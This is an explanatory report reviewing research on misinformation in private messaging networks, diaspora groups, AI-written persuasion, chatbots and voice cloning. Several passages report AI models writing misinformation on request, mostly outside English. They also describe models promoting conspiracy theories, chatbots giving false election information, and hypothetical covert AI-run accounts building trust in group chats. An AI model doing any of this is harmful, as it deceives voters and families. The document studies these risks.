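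Clergy can reach many people at once, but a weekly service is slow compared with WhatsApp. Suppose a false video enters a church group of 200 on Wednesday, and 180 members have watched it by Sunday. Even if the pastor's announcement at that day's service stopped the other 20 from forwarding it, total forwarding would fall by only about a tenth. The announcement might still change the minds of many of the 180. To limit the spread, the pastor would have to post in the group within the first few hours, before she had much time to check whether the video was real.

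## How do diaspora messaging networks differ?

Diaspora groups connect migrants to relatives who live under another government, often in a language that local fact-checkers and moderators cover poorly. A woman in Miami who doubts a video from her aunt in Caracas has to ask about it from another country, whereas a churchgoer can ask the pastor in person. She may also find that nobody has fact-checked it in Spanish. Many members distrust the news media of the country they now live in. Most research on these groups comes from the United States and Canada. Unless noted below, it concerns falsehoods in general, not AI-made ones.

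### News from relatives abroad

*Talking Politics on WhatsApp* (Riedl, Ozawa and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,544 Cuban, Indian and Mexican Americans who used the app. Keeping in touch with family back home was important to 83 percent of the Indian Americans, 66 percent of the Mexican Americans and 58 percent of the Cuban Americans. Far fewer often discussed politics on the app, from 20 percent of Indian Americans to 32 percent of Mexican Americans.

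Political news still reaches people in these networks. *WhatsApp in the United States* (Trauthig, 2025) draws on 56 interviews with members of the same three communities. Some felt guilty about leaving their country and made sure to follow and share news about it, while relatives there sent them news about the United States. Trauthig calls this "reverse news sharing". One Venezuelan interviewee didn't challenge doubtful stories about Venezuela because objecting might suggest a loss of concern for the country. That worry could keep an emigrant silent even with a cousin her own age, to whom she owes no deference.

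Distance also affects who can check a claim. An aunt in Caracas knows better than her niece abroad whether the shops there are empty, so it often makes sense for the niece to defer to her about Venezuela, but the aunt has no such advantage on American elections.

Ozawa and colleagues (2024), in *Taking the power back*, found signs of falsehoods moving in both directions between the United States and Latin America. They interviewed 12 leaders of Latino and Asian community organizations. One had noticed many Colombian YouTube accounts discussing American politics, and another described channels in Venezuela, Peru and Colombia devoted to QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about child-trafficking elites.

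The researchers also collected 450,300 messages from 24 public Telegram groups between July 2020 and December 2021, and used software to sort them into 20 topics, including election fraud and COVID-19, as the leaders had said. Some messages linked to YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, but the evidence that the same material moved through WhatsApp seems to come from the interviews. The sample can't be used to estimate how common falsehoods are, because the leaders had pointed the researchers to groups known for spreading them.

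Several leaders believed that political operators test false stories in closed apps before releasing them on open platforms. Sorting messages by topic cannot confirm this. The researchers would have needed to show that particular stories appeared in the apps first.

### Two political systems at once

Migrants' memories of another country can make a falsehood about American politics more persuasive. *Studying mis- and disinformation in Asian diasporic communities* (Nguyễn, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) quotes a Telegram message in which a follower of a Vietnamese conservative influencer claimed that communists had set up Black Lives Matter to loot and cheat donors. In the survey by Riedl and colleagues, 36 percent of Cuban Americans had read on WhatsApp that Joe Biden was a socialist or communist, twice the figure for Indian Americans. Cuban Americans' conservative politics could explain part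 of that difference.

The fullest record for Chinese Americans is *Conspiracy Theories, Lies, & A.I* (2024), by Chinese for Affirmative Action, a progressive civil rights group. The group's Chinese-language fact-checking site, PiYaoBa, logged 628 major pieces of disinformation between June 2023 and July 2024. Much of it was translated directly from English. Influencers also adapted stories to their audience, for example by warning that Biden's re-election would make the United States a one-party country, or by comparing campus protests to the Cultural Revolution. PiYaoBa set out to combat right-wing disinformation, so its records don't reliably show how much came from the left.

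Many of these readers use WeChat, a Chinese app that combines messaging with public accounts. First Draft's *It's crucial to understand how misinformation flows through diaspora communities* notes that WeChat blocks messages containing flagged keywords. A WeChat group is therefore not a closed network in the strict sense used here, because the company can read messages that outsiders cannot. A family in San Francisco may discuss an American election under Chinese censorship, which can remove corrections as well as rumors. Chinese for Affirmative Action says its own WeChat fact-checks face censorship.

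Many influencers left WeChat for Twitter because of censorship. Twitter accounted for 48 percent of the election falsehoods that PiYaoBa logged and WeChat for 25 percent, down from 54 percent during the 2022 midterms. WeChat's smaller share does not mean that falsehoods became rarer in its groups. PiYaoBa logged each item once, on the platform where its staff first saw it, and only if it had at least 2,500 views there and had spread to another platform. A story that passed only between family chats would rarely qualify.

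Campaigns elsewhere also use WeChat to reach migrants. *Contextualizing critical disinformation during the 2023 Voice referendum on WeChat* finds that domestic campaigns in Australia's vote on an Indigenous advisory body used Chinese-language outlets on WeChat to reproduce disinformation from English sources.

Shared politics may matter more than shared language in diaspora networks. Factchequeado's *Traveling conspiracy theories* (2026) reviews a year of monitoring by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. By December 2025, the monitoring covered 3,300 public WhatsApp and Telegram groups with over 702,000 participants. When Brazil put Jair Bolsonaro on trial, right-wing networks called it persecution in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In one week, more than 88,000 Spanish-speaking Telegram users saw claims that the American aid agency USAID had paid for planes to spray toxic chemicals.

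However, the institute monitored groups that share hyperpartisan content, where ideology is bound to look important. It also inferred location from telephone area codes, so a migrant who kept a Mexican number would appear to be in Mexico. The institute's founder, Roberta Braga, described conspiracy theories as scarce even in these groups.

### Exposure that people don't seek

Mimizuka, Glover and colleagues (2026) interviewed 61 Chinese, Indian and Mexican Americans in Texas for *I Don't Even Watch News (Voluntarily) on WeChat*. The interviewees did not look for news on messaging apps but saw plenty of it, including false stories. They found this frustrating but could not leave the apps without losing touch with their community. The researchers call this "socially-compelled" exposure. Close ties also discouraged people from correcting one another, and some avoided political conversation altogether.

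*Political Sense-Making under Transnational Constraint*, which draws on 24 interviews with first-generation Chinese immigrants, found that they came across political news on WeChat as a byproduct of everyday contact. In *WhatsApp, Misinformation, and Latino Political Discourse in the U.S.* (Mimizuka and Trauthig, 2022), a Venezuelan American in Miami said he woke up to about a hundred messages from all his groups. He cannot check that many each morning, and if he muted the groups, he could miss news of a birth or a funeral.

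A Mexican immigrant in San Antonio, whom Mimizuka and Trauthig call Ray, belonged to a group chat of about 15 childhood friends. They used it for jokes until one of them began filling it with conspiracy theories and anti-vaccine memes. Ray said these eventually convinced more than half of the group not to get vaccinated. This is one man's account, and some of his friends may already have been reluctant.

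Surveys give a rough idea of how often people notice falsehoods. In a survey by Riedl and colleagues, 16 percent of respondents said they often or always received false or misleading information on WhatsApp, 37 percent said they sometimes did, and 47 percent said they rarely or never did. Respondents most often blamed strangers, but 32 percent of Indian Americans said family members shared false information.

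The same survey suggests that WhatsApp is only one source of false beliefs. The table shows the share of Cuban Americans who had read each claim on the app and the share who thought it definitely or probably true.

| Claim | Read it on WhatsApp | Believed it |
|---|---|---|
| People are deliberately sneezing to spread COVID-19 | 22.8 percent | 47.0 percent |
| Some people have genetic protection against COVID-19 | 22.7 percent | 36.5 percent |
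| Voter fraud helped Biden win in 2020 | 41.1 percent | 33.8 percent |

At least half of those who believed the sneezing claim did not recall reading it on WhatsApp. Radio is another possible source. A Cuban American told Mimizuka and Trauthig that false stories from Miami's Spanish-language stations ended up in chats. Caplin News' *Watchdogs sound alarm over disinformation on Spanish-language radio ahead of midterms* reports that in January 2026 one station was still broadcasting false claims about the 2020 vote.

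In Canada, 84 percent of newcomers use WhatsApp daily, according to *Private Messaging, Public Harms* (Andrey, Rand and colleagues, 2021). In its March 2021 survey of 2,500 residents, 46 percent said that at least once a month they received private messages they suspected were false. People who got news from private messages reported more, and most of those on WeChat and Telegram received false information at least weekly. The Conversation's *Private messages contribute to the spread of COVID-19 conspiracies* adds that people of color received suspected falsehoods more often. They may see more falsehoods or be quicker to suspect them.

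A University of Waterloo team surveyed Arab, Chinese and South Asian Canadians. DISR Research Group's *Disinformation in Chat Apps* reports that 40 percent encountered disinformation in chat apps at least once or twice a week. According to its companion sheet, *Who is Sharing Disinformation on Chat Apps?*, 79 percent did not know everyone in their groups, and over 44 percent named anonymous people as the largest source of disinformation. Many diaspora chats are therefore not high-trust networks in the way a family group is, even if members share a language and a hometown.

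### A refuge, or a place with fewer checks?

Some researchers see these groups mainly as a refuge. Trauthig and Woolley (2025), in *On WhatsApp I say what I want*, interviewed 71 members of diaspora communities in the United States. They describe the groups as "counterpublics", places where people sidelined in the dominant public debate can discuss politics on their own terms. The app's design, the language and users' sense of privacy hide the groups from outsiders. Members interpret events through jokes, voice messages and memes. A student in San Antonio told Trauthig that on WhatsApp she talked only with people close to her, and that immigration was always a big issue. She felt others misunderstood Mexicans.

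The privacy of these networks also keeps out people who might object to a falsehood. Katlyn Glover studied Chinese and Indian communities in Houston and found that people were less likely to verify information from trusted networks, according to NextShark's *Fake election news on WeChat, WhatsApp*.

Both accounts can be true of the same person, because someone may feel free to speak when no outsiders are listening but still not feel free to contradict relatives. A 20-year-old Mexican American may say things about immigration in a family chat that he would never post publicly. But one student of that age told Mimizuka and Trauthig, "I am not going to argue with my grandma."

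In *Discourses of Misinformation in the Russian Diaspora*, Belinskaya and Rodriguez-Amat (2025) report that members of Russian-speaking groups challenged one another. They collected about 4,200 messages from six WhatsApp and Telegram chats and channels in Austria in November 2022, two months after Russia announced a military mobilization. Rumors circulated that Russia would ban men from leaving and that European banks would block all Russians' accounts. Some messages cited an unnamed informant in the security service.

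Other members asked for sources, and one phoned the airline Aeroflot to ask whether it had restricted ticket sales. Another told someone to delete an unconfirmed post before Russian news agencies picked it up. Moderators removed messages that broke the rules, and the researchers found less misinformation than they had expected.

These people had good reason to check, since a man who got the mobilization rules wrong might be unable to leave Russia after a visit. Three of the six groups had more than 700 members and the others had between 75 and 99, so contradicting someone there would rarely strain family relationships. Belinskaya and Rodriguez-Amat could not join family chats or see what moderators had deleted before the data was collected. Still, the contrast with Texas suggests that diaspora groups can correct themselves, and that close ties may stop them from doing so.

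A language barrier also keeps some falsehoods out. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's Parliament that French Canadians are less likely to believe misinformation, perhaps because much of it reaches Canada in English from the United States. Language could protect Chinese-speaking Americans in the same way, but influencers quickly translate falsehoods for them, while only a handful of people translate fact-checks. On present evidence, the groups give their members a freedom that public debate does not, but as a result false stories meet less resistance. No study has compared them with otherwise similar groups of non-migrants, so the size of this effect is unknown.

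### What community organizations do

Most of the organizations whose leaders spoke to Ozawa and colleagues took up fighting falsehoods only after their members kept receiving them. The most common response was to train large teams of volunteers, an idea that some organizations borrowed from rural health programs. One organization gives its volunteers text-message scripts and a flowchart of replies to common objections. Another buys ads that promote fact-checks to the audiences of outlets that spread misinformation.

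The leaders most often asked for fact-checks in their own languages. South Asian communities alone speak dozens. One leader said that searching social media for "pandemic" in English led to a COVID-19 information center, while the Spanish equivalent led to conspiracy theories. The leaders also wanted tools to monitor YouTube, where a false claim may be buried in an hour-long video.

PiYaoBa keeps its old fact-checks ready because false stories return, such as one about a California law on shoplifting that resurfaces at every election. By July 2024 the site had published 232 in-depth articles and 234 alerts, and Chinese for Affirmative Action had helped develop a tipline on Telegram. Its staff had also identified more than 150 accounts spreading disinformation in Chinese. Volunteers do much of this work. *From X to WeChat* (Hu, 2025) follows one known as "Moreless", who searches in Mandarin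 for rumors about the "No Kings" protests after putting a child to bed.

Some organizations now teach people about AI. Factchequeado has held more than 30 training sessions that included how to identify AI-generated content. Nobody seems to have measured whether such programs reduce the spread of falsehoods, and their leaders asked for ways to find out. In focus groups for DISR Research Group's *The Impacts of Mis/Disinformation*, participants said that correcting people was exhausting and sometimes led to exclusion from a chat.

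### AI-made and translated falsehoods

The studies contain few examples of AI-made content, and none is both clearly AI-made and documented in a private diaspora group.

| Item | Did AI make it? | Where people saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of Donald Trump at a cookout with Black people, shared with Chinese comments | Yes | Chinese-language social media |
| Rumor that McDonald's was leaving California | PiYaoBa suspected so | Content farms |
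| Video of Barack Obama with a Spanish voice-over, talking nonsense | Not stated | WhatsApp groups |

The comments on the Trump picture claimed that the mainstream media refused to report his support among Black voters. A reader who already distrusts American media might take the lack of coverage as confirmation. Chinese for Affirmative Action does not say whether the picture reached private chats.

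A Cuban American told Trauthig that "pretty much everyone" in their WhatsApp groups believed the Obama video. The interviews took place in 2022, and a voice actor could have dubbed the video without AI. Translation was already fast then. One leader told Ozawa and colleagues that whenever Tucker Carlson's show aired on Fox News, Spanish-subtitled versions appeared on YouTube immediately.

Chinese for Affirmative Action warned in 2024 that AI-generated disinformation in Chinese was shaping elections "with unprecedented power", but it did not report how many of its 628 items were AI-made or measure their effect on voters.

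There is better evidence that AI can help people write in languages they do not speak. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) quotes someone whose contacts used ChatGPT on their phones to translate a local language into broken but legible English. The study found AI weaker in many Indian languages, though the tools have improved since.

Safeguards may also be weaker outside English. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B would write misinformation on request in several languages, collecting 3,520 responses from each model. Both generally complied less often in English than in other languages, although GPT-4o complied even less often in Igbo, a Nigerian language. These are older models, and the experiment did not measure whether people have circulated such misinformation.

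A Vietnamese family can recognize an outsider's message by its clumsy Vietnamese, but fluent translation removes that clue. It can also create a new one. Ethan Tu, founder of Taiwan AI Labs, became suspicious of accounts that argued in high-quality Chinese and English faster than any ordinary Taiwanese user could. However, he could compare posts across platforms, while a family sees only the copy in its own language.

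Fact-checkers can use the same tools, which could save enough time to stop a falsehood from spreading. As an illustration using the earlier model, suppose that a message reaches an average of 1.5 new groups from each group it enters. Each day, half of the members who have not yet read it do so, and a fact-check cuts later forwarding by a generous 80 percent. If an English fact-check appears after one day, half of the readers see it in time and the average falls to 0.9, so the message dies out. If the Vietnamese version takes three days, only one reader in eight sees it in time, and the average is 1.35, so the message keeps spreading. Machine translation could save most of the two extra days, but a member of each group would still have to post the fact-check.

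## What can AI persuasion and voice cloning add inside a closed network?

AI can reach a family group in four ways: it can write persuasive text that members forward, answer a member's private questions in the same app, run an account that joins the group, or imitate someone the members know. Researchers have tested AI persuasion and cloned voices in detail, but mostly with strangers and outside any group.

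### Text that members pass on

To get AI-written persuasive text into a closed group, someone needs only access to an AI model and a member willing to forward it. The text looks like any other message there, and nobody knows how common it is. Garimella's annotators found no AI-written text in Indian village groups, perhaps because they could not recognize it.

In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written messages changed readers' political views, even on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*).

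*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that tried to change their minds, typically for about nine minutes. Some instead read a 200-word AI-written message. Conversation moved opinion 41 percent further than the message with one model and 52 percent further with another. These figures imply that a message shifted opinion by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10.

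In a group, a message can more than make up for that difference by reaching more people. If a message moves each reader by 7 points and a conversation moves one person by 10, the message has the larger total effect once two people read it. But the study's participants had agreed to read the message, while the Venezuelan American in Miami who woke up to a hundred WhatsApp messages might skip 200 words on tax policy.

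Tailoring the argument to the person helped only a little. Giving the models information about a participant's views or background added an average of 0.43 points, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. A campaign that wrote a different message for each of 10,000 families would be harder to trace but perhaps not much more persuasive. The experiments did not test details a neighbor would know, such as which clinic a family uses.

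The number of checkable claims mattered much more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The instruction also made some models less accurate. With it, 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model tuned in every way for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

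The falsehoods did not seem to make the model more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it persuaded people no better than before. The errors look like a byproduct of producing so many claims, so a text can mislead a group even if neither its author nor the relative who forwards it intends to deceive anyone.

### A chatbot's answer pasted into the group

WhatsApp includes a chatbot, Meta AI, so a member can ask about a rumor without leaving the app and paste the answer into the family group. It appears as a new message under her name, so her relatives do not see what she asked and may not realize that a chatbot wrote it. They may trust the answer because she is careful, even though she may not have checked it.

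No study seems to have counted how often people paste chatbot answers into group chats, but many people ask chatbots about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey in which 13 percent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, chatbots increased belief in true information and reduced belief in false information as much as searching the web did.

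The results were less reassuring when the campaign group Ekō tested chatbots before Brazil's 2026 election. Meta AI, ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Grok gave users false or misleading information and recommended candidates, in violation of electoral law, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*. This entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents is an AI-generated summary and gives no error rates. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can leave people better informed on average and still give one woman a wrong answer about her polling place, which she then passes to thirty relatives.

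Chatbots can have a larger effect when someone instructs them to take sides. In an experiment around the 2024 US presidential election, talking with a chatbot that favored a candidate raised support for that candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but they caution that real voters can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages.

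Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots are better at informing people than at misleading them. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a 100-point scale, for three versions of GPT-4o.

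| Version | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Truth had no general advantage when the AI was free to lie. When told to be accurate, the AI sometimes argued against the conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote, but it could still mislead people by presenting selected facts without context. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. Newer models have since replaced all four.

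A second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims brought belief below its starting level. Relatives would struggle to do this because they did not see the private chat and so do not know which claims to rebut.

The effects on sharing were more lopsided. The proportion of participants willing to publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant. A misleading chatbot may therefore change what people believe much more than what they pass on. But the posts were hypothetical and public, and people may send relatives a theory they would be embarrassed to publish.

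### The same ability used to inform

A pasted AI answer can also correct a false claim. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026) reports two experiments on why conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs. The 2,193 participants were Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 80 out of 100.

In the first experiment, a normal conversation with the AI lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect was about as large when the AI wrote half as much, when participants knew it would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. The effect fell to 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of a conversation, although the true figure could be as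 low as 58 percent.

This is encouraging for a niece who wants to correct her uncle, since posting one message is easier than holding a long debate. She would first need to know why he believes the theory, because the AI had read each participant's reasons before it replied. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, which members of the Uttar Pradesh groups rarely did.

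The experiment also asked participants whether friends and family shared their belief. Such agreement did not clearly weaken the effect. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed most, the AI still reduced belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did. This suggests that evidence can change people's beliefs even in close-knit groups, although the participants reconsidered theirs in private, away from their relatives.

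### An AI-run account in the group

An AI-run account would need a way into the group and a believable reason to be there. A family of twelve would notice an unfamiliar number, but members of the party-run groups in Mandi, or of many diaspora groups, might not. The account might spend months answering questions about buses and school forms before mentioning an election. By then, members would trust it much as they would a volunteer who had helped a neighbor find a plumber.

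An AI account that patiently earns the trust of a private group is still a forecast, and there seems to be no documented case of one. The nearest real examples are one-to-one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public.

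Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments that show how persuasive AI might be. They had AI models and several kinds of people try to change British participants' views on policy by text. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had. The table shows how much participants' agreement changed compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The two AI figures are calculated from the reported differences between groups.

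| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 12.9 |

The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

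Group chats impose a similar limit, since a member who posted 300 words every few seconds would stand out or annoy people. An AI-run account that wrote like everyone else would probably lose its advantage over a top debater. It could still be about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person, and unlike a debater, it could take part in thousands of groups at once.

Such an account could also influence members by agreeing with someone else's argument. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people took part in a dialogue meant to persuade both them and an AI. When the AI accepted the argument in the third turn, participants became more accepting too, and their attitudes changed more than when the AI kept resisting. Two accounts in a group could exploit this effect if one made the argument and the other agreed.

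Suspicion may limit the effect. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents that had to settle on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they thought was an AI, though this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large part of the group. A single AI in a group of forty neighbors would face the stronger reluctance, but only if someone suspected it was an AI.

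### From strangers to relatives

All these persuasion experiments used strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold over persuaders whom people already know and trust. They note that relationships can make text messages unusually effective. Two clumsy sentences from a cousin might persuade relatives more than an AI message containing thirty facts. The cousin could also forward the AI's message, and nobody seems to have tested whether his relatives' trust in him would make it more persuasive.

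The conversations in these experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers who were talking to nobody else. Members of a family group read messages between other tasks and may have muted the chat. Someone can change her mind in a private chat without embarrassment, but conceding a point to a nephew in front of thirty relatives may lower her standing.

The same audience could catch errors that one person would miss. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. But if thirty group members read a false claim and each independently had a 5 percent chance of recognizing it as false, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one of them would. The real figure would be lower because relatives tend to know the same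 things, and the person who notices still has to speak up.

Most of the persuasion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a family may return to the same argument every week for years, and the researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

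### A cloned voice or face

In India's 2024 general election, candidates used clones of their own voices to greet voters by name in phone calls and WhatsApp messages. Any deception was in the impression that the politician had taken the time to contact them personally. A voter could forward such a message to her family as evidence that the candidate knew her.

A clone of a relative's voice is different because its maker exploits a personal relationship without the relative's consent. Such clones suit messaging apps because many families exchange voice messages there all day. Nobody knows how common they are, because samples of viral messages miss them.

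Listeners have great difficulty recognizing cloned voices. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used a commercial tool to clone 40 people's voices from about four minutes of recordings each. They played real, cloned and invented AI voices to 50 British listeners, who judged 72 percent of the real voices, 70 percent of the clones and 39 percent of the invented voices to be human. People can often tell that an invented voice is artificial, but they are close to guessing when the voice copies a real person.

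Other results vary with the test:

- Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners identified AI voices as artificial about 60 percent of the time. They took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time.
- Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people classified both faces and voices better than chance.
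- The security company Doppel puts the share of people who can recognize an audio deepfake below 10 percent, according to CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*. Doppel has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figure counts people, so it is not comparable with the percentages of recordings above.

Brief practice does not seem to help people identify AI speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech, but their accuracy did not improve.

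A mother might do better with her daughter's voice than these listeners did with strangers' voices. She knows her daughter's pauses and pet names, whereas Lavan and colleagues used sentences from a standard reading passage, with breaths and hesitations removed. But she also expects to hear her daughter and may be frightened by what the voice says. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* comes closer to her situation. The researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then had 47 of those people and 47 strangers rate the results. Lavan and colleagues report from related work that how favorably people rate a clone of a familiar voice depends on how closely it resembles the real one. A poor clone that would satisfy a stranger may therefore put a mother off, but this does not establish that she would detect a good one.

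Suppose that one in 100 urgent requests for money that a mother hears in her daughter's voice is a clone. If she is no better at spotting clones than the listeners in Lavan's experiment, then when she judges a voice to be human, the chance that it is a clone falls only from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. She would learn far more by calling her daughter's usual number or asking for a family code word.

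A family group protects its members against this kind of deception, because the daughter may see the clone herself, and so may the brother who had lunch with her an hour ago. A scammer therefore has good reason to send it to the mother in a private message instead.

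## Do messages in closed networks change beliefs, votes or violence?

People who receive a false message in a private group may not believe it, and those who believe it may not vote differently or join a mob. Surveys cannot easily separate these steps, because people who receive many political rumors tend to be more political already. Researchers have therefore run field experiments that randomly assigned people to see less or more of WhatsApp during an election. They measured the effects of whatever was circulating at the time, and none isolated AI-made content.

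### Three weeks without pictures or video

Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, ran an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They paid people to give up images, audio and video, the main formats in which misinformation spreads on WhatsApp. They did not ask anyone to give up the app altogether, which they considered neither possible nor ideal.

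According to the researchers' slides, *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Facebook ads attracted 1,947 respondents in September 2022. The researchers invited 1,135 of them, and 773 enrolled. The treatment group turned off WhatsApp's automatic download and agreed not to open any picture, recording or video for three weeks, until just after the vote. They still received text messages. The control group did the same for only three days, so both groups were made up of people willing to accept the task.

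Every week, participants sent a screenshot of WhatsApp's storage information, which would reveal new downloads. The researchers also accepted only people who used WhatsApp solely on a phone, which made it harder to watch the videos on a computer.

After the vote, participants saw eight headlines, four of them true stories from mainstream media and four false rumors that fact-checkers had examined that month. Participants said whether they had seen each one before and whether they thought it was true. They also answered questions about their well-being, their policy views and their feelings toward supporters of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro.

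The treatment group recalled fewer of the false rumors, by 0.38 standard deviations. A typical member of that group recalled fewer rumors than about 65 percent of the control group did. Recall of true headlines also fell, but much less. This makes it less likely that people who had given up media were simply answering "no" out of habit, which would have lowered both figures about equally.

*Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) concludes that WhatsApp brings Brazilian voters misinformation at a higher rate than true news. Another possible explanation for the result is that someone who misses a true story on WhatsApp will probably hear it on television, but may have no other source for a false one.

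Seeing fewer rumors did not, on average, make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. It also did not change political polarization or well-being.

The average combines opposite changes among heavy and light users. Participants who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumors, while those who had rarely received any became significantly worse. The heavy users may have avoided many political clips, while the light users may have lost the little news they got from the app. But the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and a study that divides its participants in enough ways will find some differences by chance.

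### The same test in three countries

A follow-up covered three elections in 2024. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) gives the final number of participants in each country.

| Country | Election | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| India | General | 653 |
| South Africa | General | 742 |
| Brazil | Local | 825 |

One group gave up WhatsApp media, this time for four weeks. Another limited its total time on the app to 10 minutes a day according to the abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, or 5 according to the slides. The control group again changed its behavior for only three days.

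Participants in the treatment groups saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but they also saw less political news. Their ability to judge headlines did not change, nor did their feelings toward parties, candidates and other ethnic or religious groups. But they reported feeling happier and less anxious, particularly if they spent the freed-up time offline.

Researchers who study other platforms have found much the same. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate overstates both how much harmful content the average person sees and how far social media causes problems such as polarization. They also list as a misperception the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure. That belief hardly arises in a family group, where relatives choose what to forward.

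### What these experiments could miss

The experiments measured the effect of a few weeks' exposure on top of years of earlier exposure. After a few weeks without videos, a man who has received clips about corrupt politicians since 2018 will still hold the views they helped to form, and he will judge a new headline by those views whether or not he has seen it before.

The other members of his groups also carried on as usual. His sister still watched the videos, commented on them in text he could read and brought them up at lunch. If messages work partly by changing what a whole family takes for granted, researchers would have to apply the treatment to entire families to detect that effect.

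The 2022 study could also have missed small effects, and Ventura and Tucker acknowledge its low statistical power. If its 773 participants were divided evenly, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, but it would probably have missed one half that size. The AI chatbots that argued for a US presidential candidate raised support by 2 to 3 points out of 100. If such ratings have a standard deviation of about 30 points, that effect is at most 0.1 standard deviations.

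A candidate's one-point lead disappears if one voter in 200 switches to the opponent. An experiment with 740 people in each group, about the size of the 2024 study, could reliably detect only a shift of around seven points in a candidate's vote share. These studies are good evidence against large, immediate effects on the average user, but they cannot rule out that WhatsApp has decided a close race. *Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a planned international study that should be able to detect smaller effects.

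The content is also dated, since hardly anyone in Brazil received convincing AI-made video in 2022 and the tools have improved a great deal even since the 2024 elections. But better fakes would not necessarily overturn the result, because participants who avoided the older falsehoods did not become more accurate on average.

### Joining a party's group

Kevin Carney, then an economist at the University of Chicago, gave people more political WhatsApp content, rather than less, before the April 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, in southern India (Carney 2023, *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*).

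Carney used Facebook ads to recruit 3,056 WhatsApp users and offered each a link to a group run by one of the two leading parties, chosen at random. He then randomly assigned the 1,491 people who clicked, about half, to the party's real group, a copy that carried only party officials' posts, or no group at all. A program forwarded the officials' posts to the copy as they appeared.

About four weeks later, members of the real groups were better at telling true news from false, by 0.17 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from greater confidence in true headlines about the party whose group they had joined. Their belief in rumors fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. They also moved toward the party. Among those who had started out in the middle, the party's rating relative to its rival rose by 0.20 standard deviations.

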